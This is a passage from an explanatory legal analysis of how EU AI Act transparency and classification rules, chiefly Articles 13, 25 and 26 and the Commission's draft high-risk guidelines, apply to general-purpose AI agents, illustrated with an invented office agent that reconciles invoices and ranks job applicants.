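# Can transparency duties in law apply to general-purpose AI agents with no fixed use?

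## What do the transparency duties require, and why do they assume a known use?

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to give people information about a product or a decision so that they can act on it. One such duty requires the leaflet in a box of medicine. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains an extensive set of these duties for artificial intelligence. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, imposes heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, requires certain disclosures from others such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely alone. Article 13 sets out what the supplier of a high-risk system must tell the organisation that uses it.

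Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers settled that text before AI agents came into wide use. An agent can take on a new job every hour, but Article 13 makes most sense for a system with one job documented before the sale.

### Providers, deployers, models and agents

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A software company that sells a tool for screening CVs is a provider, and the employer that screens with it is a deployer. The applicant has no role in this scheme, though the Act protects applicants in other ways.

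A *general-purpose AI model* can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the usual example. To make a model useful in an office, someone has to add an interface, connections to files and mailboxes, and limits on what the software may access. The result is an AI *system*, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI system if it can itself serve many purposes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system separately, with separate duties for the company behind each. Article 13 applies to the system.

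An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. The Act has no such category. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page for businesses, European Commission officials give their preliminary view that the existing definitions of system and model are broad enough to cover agents. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act without defining it. The term appears under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the technologies that a certification body is competent to assess.

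### One agent, two jobs

Suppose a firm buys an agent and gives it access to email, shared files, a spreadsheet and a web browser. On Monday the finance team asks it to reconcile the month's invoices. The agent works out the steps itself. It searches the mailbox, opens the attachments, compares each amount with the purchase orders in the shared folder, fills in the spreadsheet, and writes to one supplier whose amounts don't match. On Thursday an employee asks it to rank a set of job applications. It reads the CVs, looks up a few former employers online and returns a ranked list.

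The agent has the same model, tools and permissions on Monday and Thursday, but the law treats its two jobs very differently. Nannini and colleagues sorted common agent jobs by the rules that each one triggers. In their table, reconciling accounts is not high-risk unless the agent also assesses someone's creditworthiness. Ranking candidates is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

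The example is invented, but lawyers already worry about similar cases. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article in CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, and someone at a customer's office does it anyway. Who is responsible for the result is a separate question. Whatever instructions the firm in our example received with its agent, the provider wrote them before either job existed.

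### Three audiences for transparency

People use the word "transparency" for information that goes to quite different readers.

Article 13 is meant for the deployer, who needs to know what to ask of the system, what to check, and when to leave it alone.

In the example, the people affected are the 60 applicants and the supplier who gets an email from a machine. They will never see a manual. Article 50 of the Act gives them much less information, chiefly that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and can also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

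Other transparency duties inform regulators and the public. Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation, which the 2026 amendment describes as serving the national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. Providers must also enter high-risk systems in a central EU database, a duty that the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* links to public transparency.

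Distinguishing these readers matters because a document that satisfies one can be useless to another. A thick technical file may give an inspector what they want without helping the finance team decide whether to let the agent write to suppliers, and a page of practical advice for that team gives the inspector no proof.

### Which systems, and from when

Article 13 covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that certain EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I), or if its intended use appears in Annex III. The law firm Paul Weiss gives recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring as examples from that annex. An agent with no fixed use is harder to classify, and its classification depends on what its provider has said about it.

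The duty is not yet in force. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but the 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 for systems that are classed as high-risk through product law. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others. The draft that covers transparency, logging and human oversight is among the unfinished ones. A provider writing instructions for an agent today therefore has to work from the text of the Article and its recital, without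 a finished standard on transparency.

Under the amendment, systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agent products change often, so this exemption may be short-lived for them, though much depends on whether a new underlying model or a new tool counts as a significant change of design. The Commission can also reduce the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 for product-linked systems where another safety law already gives equal protection, but not for recruitment systems. Until 2 December 2027, no provider owes the firm instructions for the office agent under Article 13.

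### Article 13, paragraph by paragraph

The amendment changed dates and much else, but it did not change the wording of this provision. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online text that flags every amended passage, shows no amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The type and degree of transparency must fit the other obligations that provider and deployer carry under the Act. Article 3 does not define "appropriately", and the word "it" is ambiguous. In its summary of the Article, the Commission takes "it" to mean the output, but Recital 72, part of the preamble in which lawmakers gave their reasons, refers to deployers using the system correctly and as appropriate.

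This matters little for a tool that scores CVs, because a person reads the score and then decides. An agent leaves less room for that decision, since the supplier already has the email by the time anyone in the finance team reads what the agent did on Monday. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the older regulatory picture as one in which AI affects the world only through human users. Paragraph 1 fits that picture well, because it provides for a person who reads the output before it takes effect. A firm can restore that step by making the agent ask before it acts, but it will then save less labour than it hoped.

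Paragraph 2 requires *instructions for use*, the information a provider gives deployers about a system's intended purpose and proper use. The instructions may be digital, and their content must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. These requirements are fairly compatible for a single-purpose tool, but an agent's instructions are harder to keep both concise and complete because each extra job adds pages. It is also harder to make them relevant. Under the recital, providers should consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the "target deployers", which they can do only if they have some idea of what those deployers will be doing.

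Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. The table below shows how far each item depends on an *intended purpose*, the use for which the provider intends the system. "Names it" means that the text explicitly mentions the purpose. "Presupposes it" marks a judgement that a provider would need to know the purpose before writing the entry.

| Item | What the instructions must contain | Dependence on a purpose |
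|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | None |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | Names it |
| (b)(ii) | The levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in testing and in expected use, and circumstances that may affect them | Presupposes it: accuracy is accuracy at some task |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse | Names it |
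| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, features that help to explain the output | Little |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for the particular people or groups on whom the system is meant to operate | Presupposes it |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or relevant facts about training, validation and testing data | Names it |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | Presupposes it |
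| (c) | Changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) | Presupposes it: the assessment concerns a system with a purpose |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | Presupposes it: what to watch for depends on the job |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Little |
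| (f) | Where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs | Little |

Eight of the twelve entries need a purpose, but the dependence on purpose is stronger than that count indicates. Point (b) as a whole concerns the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", and Article 3 defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A limitation of performance is therefore a way in which the system falls short of that purpose. Under a literal reading, a system with no intended purpose has no performance to report.

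A provider's guide to the office agent's job on Monday, however good, would be of almost no use for its job on Thursday. For Monday's invoices, the accuracy entry on the form could give the share that the agent matches to the right order, which the firm can check against its own books. The entry on groups of people would be nearly empty. For Thursday's job applicants, that entry becomes one of the most important, because the firm needs to know whether the agent tends to rank women, older applicants or people with foreign degrees lower than it should. The oversight entry changes as well. A sensible measure for invoices is human sign-off before any payment, while for applicants it is having a person read the files at the bottom of the list, since nobody would otherwise open them.

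The few remaining entries describe the system whatever its use. They cover whom to contact, how its outputs can be explained, what it runs on, and how to read its logs. This information is useful. Good logs, for example, would let the firm reconstruct on Friday how the agent produced its ranking, which the firm could not do for many human shortlists. But the logs would not have helped the employee decide on Thursday whether to ask for a ranking.

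### A scheme from product safety law

Article 13 takes this form because the Act has its origins in product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) observed in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, took its system of conformity assessment from EU product safety law. Nannini and colleagues place the final Act within the same tradition, the New Legislative Framework, the common set of rules behind the CE mark on toys and medical devices.

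The method is roughly the same for all such goods. A manufacturer decides what the product is for. It works out how the product could hurt someone in that use or in predictable misuse. It designs out the dangers it can and warns about the rest. Then it demonstrates conformity, applies the mark and sells the product with instructions. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, instructions should include "all the necessary information for the safe use of the product" (quoted in BSIF's *Good practice for digital instructions for use by manufacturer* (2024), a guide from a British safety-equipment trade body). That is demanding, but manufacturers can do it because there is a limited amount to say about using a respirator or a bench saw safely.

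The AI Act took some of its central definitions almost unchanged from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the law on medical devices. That regulation already defined intended purpose by what the manufacturer puts on the label, in the instructions and in its sales material. It defined instructions for use as information about a device's intended purpose and proper use, and performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. The AI Act's one notable addition was to include "the specific context and conditions of use" in the definition of intended purpose. On paper, lawmakers therefore asked makers of AI systems to be more specific about use than makers of medical devices, which makes the definition a worse fit for agents.

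The definitions are also circular. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and the instructions are the document that informs the deployer of the intended purpose. This is harmless for a glucose meter, because the device measures blood sugar regardless of what the provider writes in the leaflet. The hardware and code of a general-purpose agent don't fix its purpose in this way, so its purpose depends on what the provider chooses to write in its documents and advertisements.

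Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that systems have meaningful boundaries when they are deployed, that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides cleanly between known parties. This is an interpretation of the Act's structure, since no article states these assumptions. The text of Article 13 supports at least the first, because a provider cannot complete most of paragraph 3 without having drawn a boundary around the system.

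Product-safety law has long recognised that buyers use products in ways the manual does not describe. The European Union's Machinery Directive tied putting a machine into service to its intended purpose "or for a purpose which can reasonably be foreseen". The AI Act's equivalent is *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, expressly including other AI systems. That wording suits agents that deal with one another. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is the scheme's main allowance for uses that the provider did not choose, and item (b)(iii) requires the instructions to cover the resulting risks.

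But a use is misuse only if it departs from the system's intended purpose. If the provider sold the office agent for reconciling invoices, ranking job applicants with it is misuse. That misuse is very foreseeable in a firm that also hires people, so the instructions should include a warning about it. If the provider sold the agent for "everyday office work", ranking applicants is arguably ordinary use. If the provider named no purpose, nothing the employee does with the agent counts as misuse under the definition.

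## Does an agent with no fixed use fall under the duty to give instructions for use?

Whether ranking job applicants is misuse of the office agent depends on what its provider intended it for. Whether Article 13 applies also depends on this, because the duty to give instructions covers only high-risk systems. For the sensitive uses in Annex III, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat intended purpose as the only test of high-risk status, with some exceptions. The Commission published this draft for consultation on 19 May 2026.

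The test clearly covers a tool sold for screening CVs but not one sold for matching invoices. The office agent does both jobs, and its provider may have described it only as handling "everyday office work".

### Three readings of "intended purpose"

Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Lawyers and lobbyists have drawn very different conclusions about how this wording applies to systems that can do almost anything.

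One view is that the provider's stated purpose determines whether a system is high-risk. ACT, a trade association of small software developers, asked the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to confirm that classification follows the stated purpose and the instructions, whatever the underlying model could theoretically do. ACT was mainly thinking of small firms that build narrow products on somebody else's model. BSA, a trade group for business software companies, wanted the same principle to cover general-purpose systems. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argued that such a system should stay outside the high-risk category if its provider clearly presents it as not designed for specific high-risk uses.

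The wording supports this view on whose intention counts. The law firm Arthur Cox likewise reads the draft to mean that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. But under the definition, a provider cannot choose which of its documents counts. If the terms of service forbid screening applicants while a video on the provider's website shows the agent doing it, both are part of what the provider has specified. The definition also contains no rule for a provider that has specified a use as broad as "anything you do at a desk".

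A wider view would count every use the provider can foresee. Critics mostly attribute this view to the Commission. BSA, a trade group, complained in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the draft guidelines turn a test of purpose into a "capability test". Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may look past the provider's statement to how people actually use an agent.

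Article 3 gives this wider view little support. It refers to foreseeability when it defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but that definition covers only uses outside the intended purpose. If every foreseeable use were intended, there would be no foreseeable misuse to warn about.

The third view is that the user defines the intended purpose. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper argues that users of tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT do this "in the regulatory sense" because they choose the specific use.

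Taken literally, this contradicts Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. It draws on Article 25, under which an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But a new use changes the purpose only if the original purpose did not include it, so Article 25 cannot settle what the original purpose was. The provider also has to classify the system before selling it, so the classification cannot depend on what users later do with it. Under Article 13, a firm whose employee asks for a ranking would, oddly, become the provider and owe itself instructions for use.

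### How the text came to leave this open

Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to a scheme designed without it. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by risk and had no rules for general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council, which represents member states' governments, proposed extending high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion would have to be in good faith, and would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

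Academics objected early to regulating general systems through the ways they might be used. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker and co-authors argued that a provider cannot manage the risks of every possible use of such a system.

According to the European Parliament's research service, the final Act instead regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act gives the models their own chapter but keeps general-purpose systems, including most agents, under the ordinary definitions. It also drops the Council's good-faith clause.

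A provider can argue from that history that lawmakers considered a special test for exclusions and dropped it, so the Commission should not bring it back. The Commission can answer that the test became unnecessary because the definition of intended purpose already covers everything a provider writes about its product, including advertising.

### Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the Commission's draft

Four paragraphs of the draft's general principles address the problem. In paragraph 10, the European Commission repeats the definition and distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, it calls on providers to describe the envisaged use clearly, "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope". If they intend a system for a variety of contexts, they should describe those contexts so that anyone can check whether one is high-risk. A provider that writes only "everyday office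 work" has not described those contexts.

Paragraph 12 covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Look at how the provider presents the system in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation.
2. If these present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", look for limits.
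3. If the materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose also covers those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".
4. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or product positioning effectively promote the excluded use. Limits have to appear "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all the materials.

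Under paragraph 13, the provider makes this assessment itself, and the national market surveillance authorities supervise it.

If the office agent's provider advertises it for everyday office work and mentions no limits, the agent is high-risk under the draft, even if nobody at the company thought about recruitment. It is still high-risk if the provider bans screening applicants in its terms of service but keeps a customer story on its website in which a personnel department praises the agent's shortlists. The agent avoids high-risk classification only if the ban also covers the other high-risk uses, appears consistently, and is not contradicted by the marketing.

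The title of Smith (2026), *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, describes the effect. DLA Piper takes the view that the user decides, but concedes that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. The Commission still starts from what the provider has communicated, but it reads all the provider's materials together and treats high-risk uses as included if the materials don't mention them.

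The Commission's view fits Article 3(12) well where the marketing promotes a high-risk use, because the definition includes sales materials. The fit is less clear where the provider does not mention such a use. The definition covers a use, in its specific context, "as specified" by the provider, and a company that advertises help with office work has arguably specified nothing about hiring. A court could instead hold that a provider offering its agent for any task has also offered it for hiring. Either answer is defensible, and the Commission's guidelines will not settle the matter because they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

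The wording may also change before adoption. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that the consultation had closed on 23 July. The European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, describes the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption. In September, BSA was still lobbying over the contents of the final version. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has no formal timetable but plans to adopt the guidelines before the high-risk rules take effect.

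### Does the draft sweep in every general-purpose product?

BSA thinks so. It told the Commission that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". It argues that a general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. If failing to block them makes a system high-risk, its status depends on what it can do and no longer on its purpose. BSA adds that a change this fundamental should not come through guidance.

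This overstates what the Commission wrote. Paragraph 12 is about how providers present and limit their systems, and it does not require them to prevent every high-risk use. BSA wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses, but deleting them would change less than BSA suggests, because the main rule is in the sentence before them. The list of uses to exclude is also limited. Annex III contains some 25 numbered uses in eight areas, and the Commission describes the list as exhaustive, though it can add to it by a later legal act.

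BSA's argument from Article 25 is stronger. The article mentions general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so lawmakers evidently expected such systems to exist. The 2026 amendment also gives legal effect to a provider's exclusion in one situation. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, a provider that has "clearly specified" that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one need not help a firm that does so. BSA asks the Commission for examples of contracts and documentation that would keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category. The request is reasonable, because paragraph 12 includes the word "consistently" but gives no example of a provider that has met the standard.

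In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, replied that industry was attacking a straw man. Under paragraph 12, providers can avoid high-risk classification by genuinely excluding high-risk uses. Abeldantas argues that providers cannot claim to be unable to exclude a use, since they have already trained their chatbots to refuse help with making bombs.

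The comparison is only partly convincing. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable, but the same office that ranks job applicants might also want to rank suppliers, hotels or sales leads, so the agent would have to notice that the documents are CVs. Current models can often do that, but it is much harder to tell that applicants are being ranked when an employee pastes in a spreadsheet of anonymous test scores.

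The better argument for paragraph 12 is that, without it, a disclaimer could exempt a general agent from duties that apply to a specialist tool. A specialist recruitment tool is high-risk, and its provider has to document how it performs on different groups of people. If a disclaimer were enough, the provider of a general agent could add one line to its terms and sell the same ranking to the same employers without doing that work. Applicants would face the same risk from either product. DLA Piper observes that many general-purpose providers market their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, so the conflict between advertising and small print does arise in practice.

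CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the response of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group. The group notes that a customer can put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use that its original provider never had in mind. It wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities.

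### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from high-risk status, even if its purpose falls under Annex III, when the system meets any one of four conditions. All four describe tasks that should not materially influence a decision. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The last column below applies each condition to job applications, with invented examples.

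| Condition | The Commission's interpretation | What an agent might do with applications |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting, converting or labelling data without a value judgement | Put the details of 60 CVs into a table and mark duplicates |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Refining the result without materially changing it | Tidy the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment |
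| (c) Detecting decision patterns or departures from them | Comparing completed decisions, with proper human review of any discrepancy | Flag a shortlist that departs from the firm's earlier practice |
| (d) Preparatory task | Supplying general information without evaluating the case | Find the firm's hiring policy and the relevant law |

Ranking the applicants fits none of these. The Commission considers that a system which assigns a score or ranking does more than a narrow procedural task, and that a specific recommendation on a case is more than preparation. Even if the ranking did fit, the exemption never covers a system that *profiles* people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or reliability. Judging which of 60 people would do a job best is clearly profiling.

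Human approval does not change the classification either. The Commission reasons that a person who signs off the result does not alter the provider's intended purpose for the system. Human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring human involvement. Setting the office agent to ask for approval before it acts may therefore be sensible, but it would not take the agent out of the high-risk category. According to CADE, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe finds the draft inconsistent on this point. It argues that some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that oversight can remove high-risk status, and neglect people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

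Agents with no fixed use have a more basic problem with the exemption, because each condition concerns what the provider intends the system to do. A provider can hardly claim that a product it sells for all office work is intended for a narrow procedural task. To use the exemption, the provider would first have to confine the agent to tasks like those in the table.

Before selling the system, a provider that uses the exemption must write down the system's intended purpose, the condition that applies and the reasons why the system does no profiling. It must then register the system in the EU database. Authorities can ask for this written assessment and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. An exempt provider does not have to meet the main high-risk duties, including the duty to give instructions under Article 13.

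### Agents that work together

A provider might hope to avoid high-risk status by dividing the work. One agent could extract data from CVs, a second could look up former employers, and a third could combine the results into a ranking. On its own, the extraction agent performs a narrow procedural task.

The draft closes off this route. Paragraph 75 treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Commission expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The extraction agent in the example would therefore be part of a high-risk system. Under paragraph 76, a procedural function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and adds nothing to the examination of the case that influences the result.

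Paragraph 90 is broader and less carefully drafted. It withdraws the exemption from any system that is part of a complex system with joint influence on a high-risk decision, "or" part of complex interconnected systems such as agentic ones. Read literally, the words after "or" would remove the exemption from a component of an agentic system even where the whole system has no material influence on anyone's case. The paragraph also refers to paragraph 72, which concerns the difference between natural persons and companies. The Commission presumably meant paragraph 75, and its final version should give paragraphs 75 and 90 the same limits.

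BSA's second complaint about these passages is that a company that develops a harmless component could acquire high-risk duties because another company farther down the chain built the component into a recruitment tool. The complaint has less force against paragraph 75, which classifies the combination and leaves room to treat whoever assembled it as the provider. It is justified against paragraph 90, which classifies the component itself as high-risk. BSA also objects that terms such as "genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no reliable boundary and could cover a whole business process.

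Agents can combine while they work, but both sides assume that somebody designed the combination. The office agent, if asked for a ranking, might pass the checks on former employers to another company's agent that is sold for web research. Neither provider configured that arrangement or intended it for hiring, and paragraph 75 applies only if the linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. The draft has no rule for whose intention counts in such a case.

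### What the provider can do

The provider of the office agent has until December 2027 to decide how to sell it.

The provider could exclude high-risk uses. A term forbidding "high-risk uses under the AI Act" would probably not be concrete enough, and few employees would know what it meant. The provider would do better to name the excluded activities, such as ranking applicants, scoring credit or grading students, and to repeat these limits in its contracts, manuals and sales presentations. According to DLA Piper's summary of the draft, tools that filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, but tools that plan interviews or detect duplicate files may not be. A personnel team could therefore use the agent to schedule interviews but not to shortlist candidates.

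It is less clear whether the provider must also enforce the exclusion. Paragraph 12 refers to how providers describe the limits and does not expressly require technical blocks. Still, a provider that can see customers ranking applicants every week and does nothing would have trouble defending its exclusion as genuine. The defence would be easier if the provider built refusals into the agent or acted against customers who break the terms.

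The provider could instead accept high-risk status. It would then need a documented risk-management system, data governance, human oversight, testing and a conformity assessment, as well as instructions under Article 13. High-risk status applies to the whole system, so these duties would cover the agent even when it reconciles invoices. The instructions would also have to cover every high-risk use the provider had not excluded. For an agent sold without limits, that means all of them, including recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness, exams and asylum applications. The objection of Hacker et al. applies fully here, because no provider could seriously test one product for all these uses. It would be more realistic for the provider to support one high-risk use, such as recruitment, with proper testing and instructions, and exclude the others.

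The provider could instead sell narrower products, for example one agent for invoices and another for recruitment, each with its own manual. This is close to what ACT wants the Commission to protect. Paragraph 12 already supports this approach, since it covers systems that their providers present as broadly applicable, and a product is not general merely because it runs on a general model. The two agents might share a model and most of their tools and differ mainly in permissions and documentation. The customer would lose some of the flexibility that made a general agent attractive, but the provider would again have a known use to address in the instructions Article 13 requires.

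If the provider consistently excludes all the uses in Annex III, the agent is not high-risk and Article 13 does not apply to it. The provider then has no duty under that Article to warn the firm that buys the agent about foreseeable misuse, which the instructions would otherwise have to cover. The employee who asks for a ranking may find a sentence forbidding it, but the AI Act would not require the provider to explain how the agent is likely to go wrong if the employee asks anyway.

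## Who answers when the agent is put to a use nobody described?

The provider of the office agent protects itself by excluding the uses in Annex III, but someone at the firm can still ask the agent to rank job applicants. Article 26 sets out how a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must use a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. For Annex III systems, both articles start to apply on the same day as Article 13.

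### Following instructions that name no use

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to take technical and organisational measures to follow the system's instructions for use. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must alert the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

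Suppose the provider sold the office agent for "everyday office work", repeated that phrase in the instructions, and set no limits. Under the Commission's draft guidelines the agent is then high-risk, so Article 26 applies. An employee who asks the agent to rank applicants is doing office work, and so is following the instructions. Because the provider wrote no rule about ranking, the firm cannot breach one, but it also has no guidance on ranking.

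Several of the duties give the firm little guidance in this situation. The firm has to choose a competent overseer without knowing what the overseer must be competent in, and the accountant who can check Monday's invoices may be a poor judge of Thursday's applicants. The duty to use "relevant" input data excludes little when the purpose is office work, because CVs and invoices both qualify. Monitoring the agent on the basis of the instructions is hard when they don't describe a good ranking. The duties to keep logs, inform the applicants and stop when something goes wrong work better, because they depend much less on what the provider wrote.

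The firm can fill the gap by writing its own rules on which jobs the agent may do and who approves the result. Article 26 leaves it free to organise its staff and resources, but ties that freedom to carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so the drafters evidently expected the provider to have considered the job beforehand.

If the provider has consistently excluded every sensitive use, the agent is not high-risk, so Article 26 does not apply and the firm has no duty under it to keep staff from using the agent to rank applicants. The firm still has a duty under Article 4, which covers all AI systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law as adopted, weakened that duty. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

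### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of three situations, which the European Commission lists in its draft guidelines:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that has not been classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. The text expressly includes general-purpose systems.

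A change of purpose is the most likely of these for an office agent. Schnurr (2026) gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has not altered the system.

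The new provider then has to meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment. For recruitment, it can do that assessment itself. But it would be assessing a product that another company designed, and it would know little about how that company trained or tested it.

Article 25(2) is meant to give the new provider that knowledge. The original text already required the first provider to cooperate closely and to supply the necessary information, technical access and other help. The 2026 amendment specifies what this includes where relevant:

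- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- information about "known limitations and failure modes";
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

A firm would want to know these things before letting an agent rank people, but the first provider does not have to provide them if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

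This exception interacts badly with the draft guidelines on classification, which treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The table below applies both to a customer that uses such a system to rank job applicants.

| How the provider presents the agent | Does ranking applicants change its purpose? | Who has the provider's duties? | What must the first provider supply? |
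|---|---|---|---|
| For everyday office work, without limits | No, the purpose already includes it | The first provider | Instructions under Article 13 |
| For office work, with recruitment forbidden in the terms but promoted in the marketing | No, the marketing counts | The first provider | Instructions under Article 13 |
| For office work, with all high-risk uses consistently excluded | Yes | The customer | Probably nothing under Article 25(2) |
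| For bookkeeping only, with no mention of other uses | Yes | The customer | Documentation, known failure modes and technical access |

Under the draft guidelines, the duty to hand over information mainly applies to narrow products such as the bookkeeping agent. The provider of a general agent will seldom owe it. If that provider has set no limits, its agent was already high-risk, and the customer has not changed the purpose. If the provider has set clear limits, the limits that keep the agent out of the high-risk category will usually also release the provider from helping the customer.

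If a court instead held that a provider who never mentions hiring has not specified it as a use, the customer in the first row would be changing the purpose. Because the provider had excluded no uses, it would have to hand over what it knows. Customers would learn more about the agent but would also take on the heavier duties.

Schnurr points out that the exception needs clarifying. The Act does not say where a provider must put the restriction or what form it should take, and it is unclear whether technical safeguards must back it up. The exception is also loosely drafted. When a customer takes over the provider's role, Article 25(2) ends the first provider's responsibility for "that specific AI system". Read literally, the exception disapplies the whole paragraph, including this release. A provider that had forbidden high-risk use would then remain a provider of the changed system, while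 one that had not forbidden it would be released. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, and the end of the sentence containing the exception mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents. The European Commission says separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation.

The next three versions of the office-agent example assume that the provider has consistently excluded recruitment along with the other high-risk uses.

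### The firm decides to screen applicants

In this version, management knows about the exclusion and tells the personnel team to rank applicants with the agent anyway. The firm has changed the agent's purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

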